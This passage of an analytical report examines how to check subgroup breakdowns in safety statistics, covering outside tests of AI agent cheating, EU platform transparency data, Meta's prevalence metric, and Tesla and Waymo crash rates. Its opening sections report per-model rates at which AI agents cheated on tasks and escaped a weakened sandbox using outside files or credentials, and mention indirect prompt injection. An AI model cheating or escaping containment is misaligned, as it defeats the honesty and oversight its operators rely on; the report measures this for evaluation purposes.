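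*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and ran each variant five times.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
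| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two summaries are compatible because Gray Swan measured whether agents cheat, while the two tests on which OpenAI's models got worse measured whether the models admit difficulties.

The rates also don't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. If the 25 scenarios have equal weight, a model with a rate of 4.1% could be cheating about once in 25 attempts in each scenario, or every time in one scenario and hardly ever in the other 24. A company choosing an agent would want to know which, especially if the one bad scenario resembled its own work. Even Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others.

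Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so readers can look for such a pattern. Results for a single environment will be rough, because even the totals are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test barely separates it from the best Gemini 4 model.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that the target rate of cheating should be very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. Even at Astra's low rate, an agent with 1,000 such chances would cheat about eight times, assuming Gray Swan's scenarios are typical.

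The rankings change with the type of risk. Google's newest Gemini models did poorly on the cheating test compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Averaging the two tests would make Gemini look middling at both.

### Two outside tests that disagree

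Outsiders' figures also need cross-checking. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has its own cheating test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, more than twice Gray Swan's figure. Grok's was 78%, and Gemini's and DeepSeek's were both 75%.

CheatBench and Gray Swan both found that Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok, but their results for OpenAI seem to conflict. On CheatBench, Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second at 39%, so any OpenAI model in that comparison must have had a rate of at least 39%. In Gray Swan's test, OpenAI's models took the first four places. The simplest explanation is that the two organisations tested different versions of OpenAI's models, since GPT-6.2 Astra was only a few weeks old. They also used different tasks and may count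 different behaviour as cheating.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested its own models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

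Gray Swan found the same cheating rate for Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, as for Opus 5.5. Anthropic had also found the two models about equally well behaved. Gray Swan's result supports Anthropic's figures only mildly, because escaping a sandbox is just one way to cheat.

The outside check does not support any breakdown of the escapes, because Mythos 5.2's roughly 56 escapes could all have come from one kind of scenario. To rule that out, an outsider would need either Anthropic's results for each kind of scenario or a test that used the same kinds.

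Gray Swan has commercial interests of its own, since it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also publishes its data, so others can at least check whether its totals follow from its results.

### Has anyone caught a developer falsifying a breakdown?

None of these checks found a frontier developer falsifying a subgroup breakdown. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because none of the checks was designed to detect it. Reuel and colleagues scored how much developers disclosed, and Epoch compared totals. Gray Swan and the Center for AI Safety produced new figures without examining the developers' records. METR saw private material, but Anthropic supplied it, and the October review examined an argument about risk rather than a table of failure rates.

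The confirmed mistakes in breakdowns are minor and became known because the developer corrected them, as Anthropic did with the mislabelled charts in its June card.

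## Online platforms' reports compared with other records

An outsider usually needs a second record of the same cases to catch a false breakdown. AI developers' safety reports rarely come with such a record, but large online platforms in the European Union have had to publish one since September 2023 under the Digital Services Act, which governs how online services handle illegal and harmful content.

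The Act requires platforms to publish periodic transparency reports with totals, such as how many posts they removed and how often software made the decision. Platforms must also submit a short record of every decision to remove or restrict something to a public database, giving the reason, the date and automation's role. These records are known as statements of reasons. The database doesn't contain the posts themselves or identify users, so outsiders can count the decisions but can't judge whether they were right.

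The platforms write both accounts. A comparison can therefore show whether the accounts agree, but not whether they are true, as Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, point out. They propose a further step in which regulators or approved researchers compare the database with a platform's internal data. (The Act also requires independent audits, which a later section covers.)

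### Two counts of the same decisions

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two disclosures for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, using all 630 million records the platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. This was the first period in which every report had to follow a common template, so the researchers could compare the disclosures by computer.

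Most records concern decisions that a platform took on its own initiative because something broke its rules. The number of such decisions should be the same in the database and the report.

| Platform | Database (millions) | Report (millions) | Report compared with database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 6.6% lower |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 5.3% higher |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 9.4% higher |
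| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 53% higher |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 times as many |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 times as many |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 | 48.25 | 1.5% lower |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | about 180 times as many |
| X | none | 20.87 | – |

Facebook's counts match fairly well, although they differ by 12 million decisions. If an auditor combined Facebook and Instagram because Meta owns both, the difference would shrink to 3.9%, since the two platforms' errors partly cancel out.

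With ads and user content combined, YouTube's report has 59% more decisions than the database, a gap much like TikTok's. Only the breakdown shows that the figures for ads match almost perfectly and that the database is missing nearly all the records for user content.

Even for ads, where the number of decisions differed by only 1.5%, YouTube attributed a far larger share of decisions to automation in its report than in the database. Trujillo and colleagues put the difference in shares at 1.5 on a scale called Cohen's h, which runs from 0 for equal shares to about 3.14. That corresponds to a gap of between 46 and 68 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the number of ad decisions would have missed this gap.

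Platforms also act on notices from people who believe that something is illegal. Facebook counted 186,213 decisions on these notices in the database and 155,213 in its report, while Snapchat counted 1,755,538 and 2,961. But Snapchat's two counts nearly agreed for notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have approved to report illegal content. It counted 390 in the database and 407 in its report. YouTube's counts for trusted flaggers' notices were 1 in the database and 84 in its report.

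### What could explain the gaps

Trujillo and colleagues stress that a mismatch doesn't show what caused it. Platforms may have made mistakes, read the law differently, or counted different things. Researchers can test some of these explanations against the published numbers.

Different labels can't explain the whole gap between Snapchat's two accounts, though Snapchat may have used them, for example by treating ordinary user complaints as legal notices in only one. Snapchat submitted only 2.45 million records of any kind. Even if all of them were own-initiative decisions, its report would still contain eight times as many. YouTube submitted at most 2.9 million records that weren't own-initiative decisions about ads, so wrong labels can't account for nearly 30 million missing records.

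The Act may explain part of this gap. It exempts bulk commercial spam from the requirement for individual records, so a platform could lawfully leave spam out of the database while counting it in its report. The totals alone don't show how much of the gap comes from spam.

Late submission may also have contributed, but it probably explains only a small part of the difference. TikTok's database count was 35% below the number in its report. Half of TikTok's records arrived more than 17.6 days after the decision. If earlier records had been on time, a delay of that length would push about a tenth of the half-year's records past the end of the period.

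Some companies also struggle to separate their own data. Meta (2024) acknowledged in a Facebook report from before the common template that it could not always provide figures for Facebook alone. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X prepare its report and its database records. The report was detailed and mostly consistent, but the database records covered only illegal content, and X labelled almost all of them as AI-generated media. According to those records, people made practically every decision without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

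None of this rules out manipulation, but a platform that wanted to deceive would probably have made its two records agree. The comparison also can't detect decisions that a platform left out of both records. A similar check on AI developers would be better at catching disorganised companies than dishonest ones, unless someone outside the company kept one of the records.

### Users by country and accuracy by language

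Some breakdowns look wrong even without a second count from the same company. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Even after allowing for businesses and tourists, which can both count as users under the Act, Trujillo and colleagues put the highest plausible number at about 28.5 million.

YouTube's total for the whole EU was 479 million users. The EU has about 450 million people, but businesses and tourists could account for the difference, so a check of the total alone might have raised no concern. Google, which owns YouTube, says any overcounting is due to privacy protections that make it harder to recognise one person on several devices. But the figures cover signed-in users, whom Google should find easier to recognise.

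Platforms must also report how accurate their automated moderation is. YouTube reported that, for user content, its software classified 98.9% of all items correctly (accuracy) and caught 0.15% of rule-breaking items (recall).

Both figures can be true if violations are rare. YouTube also reported that 86% of the items its software flagged broke the rules, so almost all of the software's errors must have been missed violations. Out of a million items, about 10,800 would have broken the rules, and the software would have caught about 16 of them. Software that never flagged anything would also have been 98.9% accurate.

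YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% for user content seems more likely to reflect an unusual definition or a reporting error than filters that miss nearly every violation. If software made even half of the company's 29.95 million own-initiative decisions about such content, that recall would imply about 10 billion violations in six months, or roughly 20 for every YouTube user in the EU. For ads, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%.

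Facebook's figures are less strange but have the same weakness. Its accuracy rounds to 100%, although its recall is only 52%. An AI developer could likewise report high accuracy for a filter that misses half the harmful requests, if such requests are rare.

The Act requires these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which is the sort of breakdown missing from most AI safety reports. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown at all. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. (Trujillo and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what LinkedIn did.)

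Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content, so it used countries instead. That is a reasonable excuse, but readers can't tell from a single figure for Belgium whether moderation works worse in French than in Dutch. The law could require a breakdown by language, but Snapchat still needed a way to identify the subgroups.

### What changed after 2023

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) had made a similar comparison in *The DSA Transparency Database*, using 353 million records from the same eight platforms. The records covered the database's first 100 days, from September 2023 to January 2024. The reports had no common format and often covered different months, so small differences meant little.

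X already had the worst mismatch between its report and its records. It reported 2.05 million moderation actions over 54 days but submitted only 466,400 records in the 100 days. YouTube's report and records were largely consistent at the time, apart from some suspicious spikes in records about ads, so its huge gap for user content is newer.

TikTok's reports and database records became more consistent on the share of removals made by software. In 2023, that share was 45% in its reports and 95% in its database records. By late 2025, the two shares were fairly close, although the numbers of decisions were not. In both periods, Meta's platforms reported extensive use of full automation but didn't mark a single database record as fully automated. The earlier study suggests that Meta may have withheld that label because people check samples of the software's work.

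A false subgroup can be an innocent mistake. In one early error, Snapchat attributed hundreds of notices to trusted flaggers before regulators had appointed any. Snapchat had its own programme of the same name, and its staff had probably confused the two.

Comparisons between the two studies can also mislead, because the later one covered 184 days instead of 100 and used a different count of users. Pinterest's records rose from about 0.5 per user to 2, which Trujillo and colleagues found strikingly odd, but its average number of records per day rose by only about 50%.

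### How Meta measures what people see

Counting moderation decisions doesn't show how much harmful content gets through, or who sees it. Meta estimates this with a measure called *prevalence*, the share of all views that are of content that breaks its rules. Facebook (2019) compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

To calculate prevalence, Meta takes a sample of views and has reviewers label what appeared on the screen. If 20 of every 10,000 views were of nudity that breaks the rules, the prevalence of nudity would be 0.20%. For very rare violations, the sample contains too few cases for a precise estimate, so Meta publishes only an upper limit.

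Prevalence is a better measure than the number of removals because it includes violations that the company's systems missed. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric and said it gave the "most complete picture". But reviewers apply Meta's own rules, the sample they review excludes private messages, and the published figure combines users of all ages.

A low overall rate can hide a much higher rate in a subgroup. In late 2021, Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram was 0.02% to 0.03%. If users aged 13 to 15 accounted for 5% of views, an overall rate of 0.03% would be consistent with a rate as high as 0.6% for them. Meta didn't publish the rate for that age group.

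### What teenagers told Instagram

In June and July 2021, Instagram surveyed its users about bad experiences. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* reports that the survey covered 22 harms and had almost 240,000 respondents. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports 270,000 responses and says that 13% of respondents aged 13 to 15 had received an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) says that 19% of users in that age group reported seeing unwanted nude images in a 2021 survey.

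These percentages are hundreds of times higher than Meta's prevalence figures, but the survey gives a share of users, while prevalence is a share of views. Even a small risk per view can add up to a large risk for someone who views many posts.

According to Social Media Today, a legal complaint by 33 US states contrasted Meta's claim that only 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views contained hate speech with an internal survey in which 19.3% of Instagram users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination. Both figures could be right, because if the risk were the same for every view, someone who saw about 200 posts would have a 19% chance of seeing hate speech at least once.

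The same arithmetic applies to AI safety reports. A developer could accurately publish only the share of conversations with a harmful answer, but parents might prefer to know the share of users who received one.

The survey also covered experiences that Meta's rules allow. In a presentation that later became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) explained that an existing survey focused on violations and that the new one would include other causes of bad experiences. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who worked on the survey as a consultant, testified to the Senate that well over 90% of the problems people reported didn't technically break the rules (Bejar, 2023). He also said that in half of the cases teenagers considered most intense, the content looked harmless to outside observers.

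For example, a teenager might receive an innocent-looking message from an adult who had already sent several unwelcome ones. A reviewer who saw only that message would find nothing wrong. If the messages were private, the prevalence sample wouldn't include them.

Meta has objected to relying on such surveys. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition, and a company spokesman pointed out that the figure for nude images came from users' accounts rather than a review of posts. People may misremember when something happened, and those with bad experiences may be more willing to answer. The 13% figure therefore shouldn't be treated as exact, but prevalence can't replace the surveys because it wasn't designed to measure how many teenagers receive sexual advances.

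### What the outside assessment covered

Meta hired the accounting firm EY to assess its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021. Sarang writes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY had full access to the data it needed and to dozens of employees. EY inspected records, recalculated figures and examined Meta's internal controls. It concluded that the calculations were "fairly stated, in all material respects", in an opinion published in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022).

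EY recomputed Meta's figures but only partly checked the data behind them, since it explicitly gave no assurance about how Meta identified or labelled violations. It also didn't address whether prevalence was the right measure of users' safety.

Meta (2022) reported that it checked for calculation errors by computing each metric at least twice and investigating any difference above 0.1%. But two calculations based on the same labels will agree even if the labels are wrong.

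Changes in labeling can greatly affect reported prevalence. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this apparent increase of about half to better reviewer training and procedures. If so, what users saw may not have changed, or the earlier figures may have been too low. Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports, which could shift the figures again.

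The figures that EY checked were broken down by platform and type of violation, but not by age or region. Years earlier, a group of outside experts had found prevalence a reasonable measure but recommended that Meta add further breakdowns, such as the prevalence of certain violations in particular parts of the world (Plumb, 2019, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*). Plumb, who worked for Facebook, replied that the company would adopt some of the group's recommendations and considered a few others impractical.

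### The New Mexico judgment

In August 2026, a New Mexico judge ruled on whether Meta's enforcement reports gave the public enough information about the risks to young users. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) came at the end of a case that the state's attorney general had brought against the company.

The judge cited an internal presentation from June 2023 in which Meta acknowledged that "teens have worse integrity experiences than adults" (finding 58). "Integrity" is the company's term for protecting users from abuse and harmful content. Meta therefore knew that users' overall experience wasn't representative of teenagers' experience, though the judgment doesn't include the size of the difference.

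The judge found that the enforcement reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young people or correct Meta's misrepresentations about its platforms (finding 62). They were also hard to find (finding 63). Meta's home page didn't link directly to the section of its website that contained them, and new users didn't see a link when they signed up.

Finding 64 relies on testimony from Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness. He said the reports assessed Meta's compliance in terms of "its own ability to detect problems", and didn't give teenagers enough information to know how common experiences related to suicide, eating disorders and sexual exploitation were.

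The first part of Lubin's criticism is too broad, because prevalence includes violations that Meta's systems missed. It fits some of the other figures better, such as the share of removed content that Meta found before anyone reported it. But the second part applies to prevalence too, because the measure leaves out so much.

Meta mainly disputed harm and liability rather than these calculations. It argued that many factors affect teenagers' mental health, that research hadn't definitively shown social media to be a cause, and that US law protected it from claims over what its users post. The judge agreed that other factors and companies contributed, but held Meta responsible for its part and rejected its other two arguments.

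In an earlier phase of the case, a jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta. The verdict rested on more than the enforcement reports, since the jury also heard evidence about the platforms, their risks and the company's wider statements and omissions. It found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. To count the violations, the jury had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been.

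This is stronger evidence of selective presentation than anything outsiders have found in AI developers' reports. Meta had survey results for teenagers and knew they fared worse than adults, yet it published prevalence only for all users combined. A reasonable parent who saw the missing figures might have reached a different conclusion. But the judge didn't find that the prevalence figures were false, so the findings are not evidence that Meta manipulated them.

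The judge ordered Meta to show users under 18 in New Mexico a banner at least once a week, with links to its safety information and the part of its website that contains the enforcement reports. Meta must also keep its research tools available, and university boards, rather than the company, must decide which researchers qualify. None of the disclosure orders requires Meta to publish prevalence by age, so a teenager who follows the link could find only the overall figure.

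### Facebook's missing American users

Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how people interacted with links and told them that it covered all of its US users. In September 2021, The New York Times reported that the dataset left out about half of them. The missing users were those who hadn't engaged with enough political pages for Facebook to classify their political leanings.

Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, discovered the omission by comparing the dataset with a public report Facebook had released the month before. That report, now called Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, covers the most-viewed public content on Facebook. The two sources should have matched but didn't. Facebook apologised to the academics and blamed a technical error.

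The omission was especially harmful because the missing half of users differed from the rest. Suppose 20% of politically active users clicked on a misleading news story, but only 4% of the others did. If the groups were the same size, the true rate would be 12%, but a dataset containing only the politically active users would show 20%. Recalculating the rate from that dataset would give 20% again, so it would not have exposed the error.

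Giglietto needed only another publication with an overlapping set of users, not access to Facebook's internal systems. Some AI developers already publish studies of how people use their models. If they used the same categories in their safety reports, outsiders could check whether a subgroup in one publication was missing from the other.

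## Crash statistics for automated driving, by road and driver

Carmakers usually summarise the safety of automated driving as miles per crash, the distance driven with the system on divided by the number of crashes. Like an AI developer's overall failure rate, this figure depends on both where people use the system and how well it works. Drivers use assistance systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so a system can look safe even if it has no effect on crashes.

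The mix of roads can greatly affect crash comparisons. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, used a US study that had recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars. They had 386 crashes serious enough to report to the police per 100 million miles on motorways and 776 on other roads. In another study, mostly of Teslas, 93% of the miles driven with Autopilot (Tesla's older driver-assistance system) were on fast roads, compared with only 30% of the miles driven manually. If Autopilot made no difference to safety, these figures would give one crash every 242,000 miles with it and one every 152,000 miles without it, so it would appear to prevent 37% of crashes.

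### Adjusting for roads and drivers

Starting in 2018, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for Autopilot and for manual driving with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall recalculated the rates up to March 2021, first as if both kinds of driving had taken place on the national mix of roads, and then as if Tesla's owners, who are mostly middle-aged or older, had the same ages as other US drivers. The table gives average crashes per 100 million miles.

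| | Autopilot | Manual, with active safety | Autopilot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla published them | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% |
| Adjusted for roads | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% |
| Adjusted for roads and age | about 50 | about 55 | 10% |

The age adjustment raised the crash rates with and without Autopilot by about 11% each, so it matters only for comparisons with other makes of car. After the road adjustment, the crash rate was higher with Autopilot in two of the 11 quarters.

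The remaining 10% is uncertain because it depends on 28 cars driven mostly around Boston, and on the assumption that Teslas crash about twice as often per mile off motorways as on them. In Tesla's 2025 figures for manual driving, discussed below, that ratio is about 3.5 for crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint. With that ratio, Autopilot would come out about a third worse than manual driving, although Tesla's 2025 road categories don't match Goodall's. The adjustment therefore shows only that most of the published advantage could have come from differences in the roads driven, not that Autopilot was slightly safer.

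Tesla's original comparison looks like selective presentation. The rates may all have been correct, but a reader who knew which types of road they came from would have drawn a different conclusion. Tesla can now sort its miles by road type, though that doesn't prove it could do so in 2018.

### The 40% drop after Autosteer

In January 2017, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. NHTSA describes Autosteer as the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quickly tweeted the finding, and Fortune (2017) reported it as support for his claims that Autopilot prevented accidents. NHTSA didn't publish the number of crashes or miles behind the finding.

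Quality Control Systems, a Maryland statistics firm, requested the data the following month under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in June 2017 after receiving no decision. In July, NHTSA told the firm that it had refused the request on the grounds that disclosure would probably harm Tesla's competitive position. The government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request, following a court opinion against NHTSA's position. The firm's reanalysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), found that NHTSA had counted crashes before Autosteer was installed without counting all the miles driven before installation.

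| Mileage records | Cars | Airbag crashes and miles before | Airbag crashes and miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Gap between last reading before and first reading after | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 in none | 46 in 78.4 million |
| No reading before or after; NHTSA assumed Autosteer from new | 14,791 | 3 in none | 32 in 41.5 million |
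| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million |

The bottom row gives NHTSA's result, a fall from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles. But among the 13% of cars with complete mileage, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21.

The gap in the second row covers about 59 million miles that NHTSA left out. If the cars drove all of them before Autosteer was installed, the overall crash rate before installation was about 0.70, lower than the 0.81 afterwards. If they drove all of them after installation, the later rate was only 0.65. The data therefore can't show whether crashes became more or less common.

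The 59% rise also doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes. The data left out cars that were wrecked before they could receive Autosteer, which makes the period before Autosteer look safer than it was. Quality Control Systems also found that cars with more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash, an odd result that made it doubt the accuracy of even the complete records.

In 2018, NHTSA began calling its own assessment "cursory". It responded to the reanalysis by saying it was reviewing the report "with interest", according to Claims Journal (2019). The evidence supports a finding of error by NHTSA, not manipulation. NHTSA had asked Tesla for the mileage at installation, but Tesla supplied odometer readings from before and after installation, and nobody has established why. An AI developer could make the same error if it kept all the failures from before it added a safeguard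 but only some of the conversations from that period, then claimed that the failure rate had fallen.

### An average outside its own range

In January 2023, Tesla revised its old quarterly reports. It merged manual driving with and without active safety features into one category. It also said it had removed duplicate crashes, crashes without a restraint deployment, and invalid mileage. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the new figures with archived copies of the old ones.

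A merged rate should lie between the rates of its two parts, but in seven of the 11 quarters with both sets of figures, it was higher than either. The average rates for manual driving were 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features, 69.7 without them, and 71.3 when the two were merged. An earlier study had found that drivers left 93% of front crash prevention systems switched on, so the merged rate should have been close to 48.7.

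The revision increased Autopilot's apparent advantage from an average of 43% over manual driving with active safety to about 61% over the new category. Tesla's corrections might explain the inconsistent averages, since removing invalid miles raises a crash rate. Tesla might also have used an unusual definition of active safety or left some data out. Goodall could not tell which explanation was right without the underlying counts.

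### Tesla's figures in 2026

Tesla's current reports cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a newer system that also drives on city streets while a person watches. The reports separate motorways from other roads, and minor collisions from major ones, in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys. They compare FSD with manually driven Teslas and with an estimated US average. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the November 2025 report had no separate figures for deaths and didn't account for differences between drivers.

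Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting an application for European approval, is much more detailed. It includes these rates of major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025.

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD rate | Manual rate, with active safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
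| Busier town roads | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

In the totals, FSD appears to have 61% fewer major collisions than manual driving. If manual drivers had used the same mix of roads as FSD, their major collision rate would have been 0.394, and FSD would have had 49% fewer. Because of the difference in road mix, a system with no effect on safety would have appeared 22% safer in the totals if it were used on the same roads as FSD.

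Easier driving may still explain part of the 49%. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust these figures for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose when to use FSD based on these conditions. The FSD figures also cover only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, and Tesla doesn't state the same limit for the manual group. Tesla says that it and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent several months checking the collision data, including whether each crash was labelled with the right driving mode. That check could catch mislabelled crashes, but it couldn't remove the effect of drivers' choices. AI agents raise the same problem if users give them the easy tasks and do the hard ones themselves.

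Tesla's public claims have been much bolder. In 2025, its finance chief said that a car on FSD was ten times safer. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had counted only crashes with airbag deployments for its own cars, but compared them with federal data on all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them less severe. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, used only airbag crashes for both sides, Tesla's advantage in distance between crashes fell from tenfold to about threefold. The Teslas were also newer, with an average age of 4.1 years, compared with 12.8 for all US vehicles.

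The choice of comparison also matters within Tesla's own figures. Koopman calculates that, on motorways, FSD went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the estimated US average, but only 1.8 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' questions. Its methodology page argues that the towed-vehicle data are the closest federal match for its major collisions, that comparing Teslas with other Teslas is the most valid test, and that the US average only reinforces the result. According to the same page, the US average for each type of road is partly an assumption. Tesla takes the total from federal data and splits it using the ratio of motorway to other crashes in its own manually driven fleet, so the total could be right even if the split were badly wrong.

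The tenfold claim meets the test for selective presentation, because the better comparison was available in the same federal data and would have changed a reasonable reader's view. Senators Markey and Blumenthal suggest in a June letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that the choice may have been intentional. Neither they nor Reuters produced an internal message or testimony showing intent, so manipulation remains unproven.

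### Checking Tesla against federal reports

US carmakers must report serious crashes to NHTSA if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. In its statistics, Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. The company says this allows for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take over. Koopman objects that drivers can take longer than that, and that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them to Tesla. AI developers similarly have to decide whether a failure still counts against an agent after its user has stepped in.

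The federal reports are a second record, but a poor one for calculating rates because they contain no mileage. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla also blacks out the crash description in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information. Lambert identifies fatal crashes by matching the remaining details, such as the city, vehicle and time, with local news and police accounts. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. This work shows what happened in particular crashes but can't establish whether FSD is safer than manual driving.

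*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the newsletter analyst Motorhead (2026), sorts the federal reports by road. In the first nine months of 2026, airbag crashes involving Tesla's assistance systems rose by 160% on motorways, to 536, and by 186% elsewhere, to 414. Over roughly the past year, the share of FSD miles driven off motorways grew from 36% to 42%. At the rates in Tesla's European filing, that shift would raise the overall rate of major collisions by about 7% even if FSD became no worse on any road.

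These figures imply that about 41% of the airbag crashes in the first nine months of 2025 happened off motorways, while Tesla's filing puts the share at 63% for FSD's major collisions over nearly the same period. The two sources may define motorways differently, and the federal count includes Autopilot, which people use mainly on motorways. The mismatch is a reason to ask for the individual records, but it doesn't prove that either breakdown is false.

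Critics can also overlook the mix of roads. Fortune (2026) compared city driving with driving on all roads. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed about once every 57,000 miles, four times the rate implied by Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver. Manually driven Teslas have about 1.4 times as many minor collisions per mile off motorways as they do overall, so a fairer comparison would reduce the gap to about threefold. Even that may be too high, because companies must report every known robotaxi crash, however slight.

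### Waymo's comparisons by city

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, avoids several of these problems. Its cars have no driver who can take over on difficult roads. Reuters reports that Waymo compares specific kinds of crash, such as those where airbags deploy, with human crashes in the same cities, and adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods its cars use. It works with outside researchers and publishes its results in peer-reviewed journals. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, calculated human crash rates for urban areas in four states, separating motorways from surface streets and dividing crashes by type and severity. Koopman cites Waymo's claim of 79% fewer airbag crashes than a human benchmark, and he considers that benchmark much more nuanced than Tesla's.

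Earlier comparisons were weaker. Goodall describes one from 2016 that set Waymo's crashes, mostly on local roads, against estimates from the California Highway Patrol, which mainly covers larger roads. Another, from 2017, compared all Waymo crashes serious enough to report with only the human crashes that people had reported. That was unfair to Waymo, because many human crashes never reach police records. But the study's sample also included too many high-risk drivers, which made Waymo look better.

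Newer benchmarks still depend on police reports. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Researchers must correct for this, and the correction matters more for minor crashes than for those severe enough to set off an airbag. Crash rates also omit dangers that don't involve a crash. For example, the senators' letter cites a news report that five Waymo cars blocked first responders during a shooting.

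John Scanlon of Waymo told Reuters that the company has to be "really careful with the language we use", and Waymo points out shortcomings in its own data. None of these objections is evidence of manipulation or selective presentation.

Outsiders can compare Waymo's crash counts with federal reports, but those reports don't show how far its cars drove in each city. Suppose a robotaxi company had 20 crashes in 20 million miles in one city and ten in 20 million miles in another. By attributing five million of the second city's miles to the first, it could report rates of 0.8 and 0.67 crashes per million miles instead of 1.0 and 0.5. Every crash would match the federal record, and the combined rate would still be correct. The senators have asked NHTSA to require companies to disclose their mileage and the types of road they use.

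## Manipulated breakdowns in accounts and official statistics

Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), one of the world's largest food-processing companies, moved profits between its divisions much as the invented robotaxi company moved miles between cities. In 2019, 2021 and 2022, it added a total of $34.5 million to one division's profit and subtracted the same amount from two others, so the company's overall profit didn't change.

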